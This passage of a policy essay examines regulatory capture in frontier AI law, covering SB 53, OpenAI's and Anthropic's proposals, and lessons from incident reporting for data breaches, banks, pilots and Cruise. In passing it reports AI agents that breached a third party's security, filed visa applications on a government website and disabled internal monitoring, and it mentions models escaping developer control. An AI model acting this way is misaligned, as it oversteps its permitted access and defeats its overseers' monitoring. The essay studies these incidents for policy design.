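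A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a selfish reason for such an endorsement. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it has little more to spend while its competitors have to catch up. That may well have been part of Anthropic's thinking. But if a practice is worth having, the public gains when other companies adopt it, and those above SB 53's revenue threshold can afford to.

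Amodei's post contains better evidence for the charge of weak rules. He says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53, but the bill's author had to make concessions until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. If that is right, the largest developers had something close to a veto over the bill, which reflects badly on the industry as a whole, even though Amodei tells the story to defend Anthropic.

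His other defence is that a weak law can lead to stronger ones. He says SB 53 made it possible to promote tougher bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key part in Illinois's law. Illinois did add the audits that California had dropped, which it could do because SB 53 does not limit what other states may require.

### David Sacks's accusation

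On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

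Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main requirements. His reply answers the charge for SB 53, but not for every state AI bill that Sacks may have had in mind. Many of those bills had no such exemption, though Anthropic was not the main force behind most of them.

Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Wei and colleagues doubt that some are sincere, particularly those from companies that would benefit from having no rules. Their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz, which fought SB 1047.

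### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI legislation in June 2026. On 21 August, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to request changes to the law. The request came ten days before the Legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, which left little time for amendments.

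OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen safeguards throughout development against models that get around internal security. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

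That definition fits the Hugging Face breach, which was already widely known. It would probably not cover the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a public government website. It also would not cover the agents that OpenAI later found could disable monitoring inside the company, because no third party was involved. California would have closed the gap that embarrassed OpenAI but left out some warning signs that federal guidance now covers.

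In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) raises the argument that regulation could give OpenAI a moat against competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work, used a meaningful amount of computing power and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. If California required the same safeguards of everyone, OpenAI would lose little by comparison because it had already paid for its own.

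Whether the request would create a moat depends partly on which developers would have to do the monitoring. SB 53 already requires incident reports from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If legislators added the monitoring duty to that provision, it would apply even to a start-up with no sales, whereas limiting it to large developers would mostly burden Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. It also matters whether the cost rises with a company's size. A monitoring system that uses 2% of a company's computing power is expensive for everyone, but it takes the same share from a small lab as from a large one.

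### Money for elections

AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei says Anthropic's spending is meant to counter Leading the Future.

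The money committed to Leading the Future would have covered one company's illustrative compliance costs for fifty years, so the donors are unlikely to be worried mainly about the cost of today's reports. They have much more at stake in what later laws might require and in whether Congress overrides state laws.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and some numbers missing. The bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator. It sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and a revenue test of $500 million. The biggest laboratories would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents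 within days and hire outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days.

Safety advocates objected most to the bill's rules on evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with Commerce and that laboratories could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Illinois has the same rule on fees. But evaluators would certify their own fitness, and Commerce could not set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require a licence for evaluators that assess the largest developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), expected auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

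The draft would also make it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

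The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would surely consider that anyway when deciding whether the risk was imminent, but the omission suggests the drafters were thinking more about the people an order would harm.

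The draft would override state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but states would keep their laws on matters such as child safety and civil rights. According to Hashim, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to tighten them. But Hashim thought the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

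Anthropic had publicly asked for more. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators, and that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the leaked draft as a translation of that proposal into legislative language, although the draft omitted the standards for evaluators.

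### The defence of the court order

The best defence of the draft is that a government can abuse the power to halt a model. Anthropic had learned this in June, when the Commerce Department's export controls forced it to withdraw two models without a public explanation. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's reply to the critics, in which he compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers and argued that such a substantial power needs protection against abuse. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that officials never use the power when they need it.

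Mowshowitz answers that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Even under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but would let officials suspend a model and have a court review the decision quickly afterwards. He also points out that a laboratory would choose its own evaluators, who may be the government's only source of information from inside it.

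The draft might not even have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers, in which case Commerce could use export controls again and avoid the court. Stanciuc, however, reports that it would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. That would take away a power the government has already used and leave it with nothing as quick.

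Amodei further argued in December that an agency with unlimited discretion may approve models too easily because nobody makes it work carefully, while one that has to justify its decisions in court becomes more rigorous. This is plausible for a licensing agency, which has to decide on every model. But under the draft, Commerce would act only when it wanted to stop a model, and it may not bring a case it expects to lose.

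Anthropic conceded part of the criticism. Cimino said the company would revise the language on state laws to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Amodei said that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill, that the text overrode too much state law, and that he had not read it himself. He promised to support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and federal law that mainly sets a minimum standard. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

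The draft does not support Sacks's accusation, because its revenue test would protect start-ups and it would restrain the states he accused Anthropic of stirring up. It fits the charge of weak rules much better, because it combines a limited federal power with a ban on stronger state laws. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic acted out of commercial interest or fear of an arbitrary government, since it could have proposed the same court procedure for either reason. No member of Congress has introduced the draft, so it is at most an attempt at capture.

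### What researchers have found

The most direct study of capture in American AI policy supports focusing on weak rules. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and experts from think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews discussed companies using policy against their competitors, and two of those experts doubted it was happening.

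The experts most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials at private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or give them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold damaging facts and publicise favourable ones |
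| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

Reporting laws most directly address information management. Agenda-setting is harder to counter, because a company can influence what a law requires long before it files a report. Several experts worried that voluntary safety policies such as Anthropic's were setting the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later required large developers to publish frameworks much like those policies.

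The study is small, and its interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. One expert said companies weren't trying to build barriers to competitors because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business, which is no longer true. Another said such barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, and that argument has become stronger since. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

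*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors in recent decades. It warns instead that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from the technology. They would have many opportunities to do so through an agency that licensed every use of AI, but few under a law about catastrophic risk.

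Later research has found many more examples of industry influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and efforts to evade or reinterpret existing law, and the most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers say they did not try to quantify the extent of capture. Their definition is also very broad, since it can include a company breaking a privacy law, which does not necessarily involve capturing a regulator. Still, most of the pressure they describe is for less regulation.

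Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* gives the same impression, though it relies on public information.

### People who change sides

Former officials are valuable to AI companies because they know the rules and the people who enforce them. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from parts of the AI Act, which would have helped the company. Another example was a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

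More recent moves involve the bodies that test models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, moved the other way in 2024, when he became the American institute's head of AI safety.

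Think tanks and foundations are part of the same network. Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in Congress. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. Critics see the fellowships as a way for Anthropic's views to reach legislators. The fellows' supporters can answer that Congress badly needs people who understand AI, and that Open Philanthropy was worried about AI risk before Anthropic existed.

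These moves don't prove that anyone changed a policy to please an employer, and the experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024. Several expected it to matter more once there were rules to enforce. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when most credible experts had some connection to the industry. A ban on hiring from laboratories would leave an agency with hardly anyone who could understand the reports. Public funding for independent experts, and waiting periods before officials can join the companies they supervised, would do less damage than a ban.

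### Which features favour incumbents

A reporting law most clearly favours established companies when it imposes large fixed costs on everyone. A high compute threshold and a revenue exemption remove most of that advantage. Mandatory audits could bring some of it back if good auditors are scarce and the largest laboratories book them first. Duties that only the owner of a closed model can perform, such as monitoring every copy, would favour OpenAI and Anthropic over developers that release their weights. Secret standards, like those in the White House's testing framework, also help insiders, because newcomers cannot prepare for them.

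Short incident reports and whistleblower protections do little to shield incumbents from competition. Published safety frameworks may even help new competitors, who can copy methods that the leading laboratories spent years developing.

Incumbents would benefit most from a weak federal law that also prevented states from passing stronger ones. Start-ups would benefit too, but the biggest developers have the most to lose from stricter rules and the most influence over whether Congress ever revisits the law. If the federal law only set a minimum, a company that had weakened it in Congress would still have to persuade legislators in California, New York and Illinois not to pass stronger laws.

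## What reporting duties did in other industries

No AI reporting law has been in force long enough for anyone to measure whether it prevents harm. But governments have collected similar reports from other industries for decades, and researchers have studied some of the results. The best statistics are on data breaches, because American states passed reporting laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without them.

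### Data breaches and identity theft

A California law has required organisations since 2003 to tell people when someone has obtained their personal data without permission. All 50 states had such a law by 2018. Legislators hoped that people who received a notice would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid having to send one.

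When a law requires companies to disclose data breaches, those that used to keep breaches quiet start reporting them, so the count can rise even if security improves. Comparing counts from before and after the law therefore does not show whether it worked. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) instead used identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. California will have the same difficulty with SB 53, since a rise in reported AI incidents could mean either that more incidents happened or that companies reported a larger share of them.

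Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that didn't. Suppose complaints rise from 100 to 120 per 100,000 people in a state with a new law, and from 100 to 128 in a state without one. The estimated effect of the law is then eight fewer complaints per 100,000 people, or about 6%. This comparison removes the effects of national trends and lasting differences between states. It would be misleading if states passed laws because identity theft was already getting worse there, but Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft acted no sooner than others.

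They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. A draft that put the figure at 5.7% gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%, so the true effect could have been quite small. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. An even earlier draft, from 2008, had found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*

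A notice also helps only if someone acts on it. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring on offer.

Later studies had different results. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no long-term fall in the misuse of data. Their breach counts have the weakness that led Romanosky and colleagues to avoid such counts, but their result on misuse does not. In *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (2023), Vaaler suggests that some companies may accept the risk and buy insurance.

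*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examines individual provisions of these laws. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic" state, a weighted average of states without it. The weights were chosen so that the two had similar rates of identity theft before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap between their rates after adoption.

| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
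|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for notices | −9.3% |
| Right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

Results varied widely around these averages. Reports of identity theft rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina after those states gave consumers a right to sue. Kesari's study also does not establish why notifying a regulator helps. Still, the result gives some support to confidential reporting to an agency, which can investigate a company in ways a notified customer cannot. Together, the studies suggest that breach laws had a modest benefit at best, and that their effects depended on the details of each law.

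### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) explains how this duty can lead banks to file so many reports that the reports stop being useful. A bank knows more about a transfer than it can fit into a short report, so the government mainly sees whether the bank reported it. The government fines a bank if it later proves money laundering in a transfer the bank did not report, but it does not fine a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

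Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering and that the bank's checks classify 90% of both criminal and legal transfers correctly. Out of 10,000 transfers, the checks flag 90 of the 100 criminal ones and 990 of the 9,900 legal ones. If the bank reports only what it flags, one report in 12 concerns a real crime.

The other 8,920 transfers include ten crimes that the checks missed. The bank will report these transfers too if the fine it expects for staying silent exceeds the cost of filing:

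β × I × F > c

Here β is the chance that an unflagged transfer is laundering (10 in 8,920), I is the chance that the government would uncover the crime without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. With I at 5% and c at $100, the bank will report everything once F passes about $1.8 million. Only one report in 100 then concerns a crime, the same proportion as among all transfers, so the reports don't help investigators decide where to look. In the model, raising the fine first increases prosecutions and then reduces them.

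In a 2006 draft, Takáts argued that American experience fitted this pattern. Fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, but prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities for other reasons, especially after the attacks of September 2001, so these trends don't prove the theory. Takáts suggested lower fines, a fee for each report, and a period without fines for banks with a good record.

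By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can examine how carefully a bank chooses what to report, whereas the fine in Takáts's model depends only on what the bank missed.

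The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, received 4.8 million of them in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Ten institutions filed about 45% of the 2024 total, according to FinCEN (2025).

Investigators use the reports, running 63.9 million searches in 2025 on a database that also holds other kinds of financial report. At least one filing concerned the main subject in 88.6% of the criminal cases that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened. But only 11.7% of its investigations began with a filing, so the reports more often support an investigation than start one. The Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the system, points out that this measure of the reports' value has fallen for four years in a row.

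These figures don't show how many of the 4.8 million reports anyone read. A search may return thousands of reports, and a report about a suspect may have added nothing to the case. In a report quoted by MeriTalk, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that police agencies usually don't record whether a bank's report was useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped.

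Banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that agencies had opened only about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's portal. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Doing so would have raised it to about $73,000 by 2023 and eliminated at least 90% of the reports. A fixed compute threshold for AI has a similar flaw, because it covers more models as computing gets cheaper.

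In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes by their effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance". Treasury officials conceded that the system too often measured success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

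In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

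The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976. The FAA chose NASA because pilots would be reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Reporting is voluntary and open to pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

A report also protects the person who files it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the terms. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

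- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot should have known about it.

A pilot who drifts from an assigned altitude often can't be sure whether anyone noticed. Filing a report takes a few minutes and removes the small risk of suspension that comes with staying silent, so the pilot has a selfish reason to describe an error that might never have been discovered. Because the system excludes accidents, nobody can use it to escape punishment for a crash.

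Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They can phone the reporter for details before removing the reporter's name and returning the part of the form that has it. NASA later destroys the original report.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to those who could act on them. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that pilots and controllers had charts showing different directions for the same holding pattern. Reports to NASA also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity during critical stages of flight.

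NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA, 2026). That count doesn't measure how dangerous flying is, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report, and the share may change when pilots hear that reporting protects them. Analysts also combine several accounts of one event into a single record and fully code only some of the records. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is not evidence that individual flights became safer.

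NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable", so the case for it rests on particular hazards that people reported and someone then fixed. The system is good evidence that people share information when they are protected from punishment, but weaker evidence for a legal duty to report, because its reports are voluntary.

### The fact that Cruise left out

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, issued its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver-assistance systems. The main test is whether the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company isn't exempt from reporting just because the software handed control back to a human right before impact.

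On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing a false report* (2024).

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. The report therefore described an accident that a human driver had caused and that the car perhaps could not have avoided. The dragging was a software error that any Cruise car might have repeated, but a regulator who read only the report would have had little reason to examine the software.

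NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November, the company admitted to a federal criminal charge of submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperate and send them annual reports. They gave the company credit for promptly investigating itself after the false report, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

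Two million dollars was a small sum for General Motors. California penalized Cruise more severely by suspending its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California could suspend Cruise's permits because driverless cars need them, but it has no permit to withdraw from an AI developer that files a misleading incident report.

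NHTSA loosened its order in April 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report some driver-assistance crashes in which the only consequence was a towed car. NHTSA's chief counsel said manufacturers would spend less time on "unnecessary process" (quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025)). In 2026 the agency asked for comments on continuing to collect the reports. Companies must still report crashes that send someone to hospital, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026), so the amended order would still cover the Cruise crash. They don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so the crash data can't show which company's cars are safest.

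### Designing a duty for AI

The 30-second rule is a good trigger because a company can check it quickly without deciding who was at fault. SB 53 requires a developer to judge whether a model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk, which is much easier to dispute. A similarly factual rule for AI might require a report whenever an agent reaches any computer outside its test environment. The Hugging Face breach would have met that condition on the first day.

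Kesari's finding about low-risk breaches is a better argument for requiring fewer public announcements than for requiring fewer confidential reports of near misses. Breach notices go to ordinary people, who may stop reading them if they receive too many, but near-miss reports would go to specialists, as they do at NASA.

The banking case suggests that heavy fines can overwhelm an agency with reports, and the Cruise case suggests that light ones may not deter a cover-up. But the bank in Takáts's model is fined for misjudging a doubtful transfer, whereas Cruise was penalized for omitting something it knew. An AI law could make the same distinction, with severe penalties for knowing omissions and lenient ones for honest mistakes about whether an event qualified. The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day for any violation could push developers towards defensive filing if regulators applied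 them to borderline cases.

Takáts also assumes that banks report other people's crimes honestly. An AI developer reports on itself, as Cruise did, and has more to lose from being candid. Over-reporting is therefore probably a smaller danger in AI than under-reporting, at least when the event would embarrass the company.

NASA's terms suggest how to protect candid reporting without excusing recklessness. They cover unintentional violations, exclude accidents and set a short deadline for reporting. Proposals for safe harbours in AI have similar aims, but they would protect companies, whereas NASA's system protects individuals. An engineer at an AI laboratory usually has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal, and a regulator's promise of leniency to the company does not stop it from dismissing the engineer.

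An agency also needs enough people to read what it receives. If ten developers each had OpenAI's record, they would file 800 reports in total, and ten analysts could read each one closely and ask questions about it. FinCEN cannot do that with the 13,000 reports it receives a day. Automated monitoring could greatly increase the number of AI reports. Anthropic searched about 481 million test transcripts for its incidents, and a filter that flagged one in 100,000 would produce more than 4,800 reports from that company alone.

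### Where AI differs

Because there are few developers, their reports are easier to read but harder to keep anonymous. A report of a pilot's error could come from any of thousands of cockpits. If NASA's counterpart for AI described an unreleased model escaping during a hacking test, people in the industry could probably guess which developer had built it.

Researchers will also struggle to measure whether AI reporting works. Romanosky and colleagues had data from 50 states over 16 half-year periods, with more than 150,000 complaints a year, and their estimate was still imprecise. Only three states have enacted frontier AI laws, and developers sell the same models everywhere. If SB 53 made a model safer, people in Texas would benefit as much as people in California, so a comparison between the two states would show no effect.

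AI also changes faster than the industries in these cases. A warning about a mountain near an airport remains useful for decades, but a warning about one model's behaviour may be out of date when its successor arrives a few months later. Reports about sandboxes, monitoring and internet access should stay useful for longer, because developers can repeat the same mistakes with a new model. Even so, an annual summary would reach other laboratories too late to prevent many of those mistakes.

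The most difficult difference between AI and these other industries is that the worst harm from AI might come all at once. Millions of Americans suffer identity theft every year, so researchers can measure whether a law reduces it. Aviation could learn from near misses and crashes, and even after a crash that killed 92 people, the rest of the industry could still change its procedures. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could be the first of its kind and far larger. Several years without one would not show that the reporting system had prevented it, and regulators might have only near misses to learn from.
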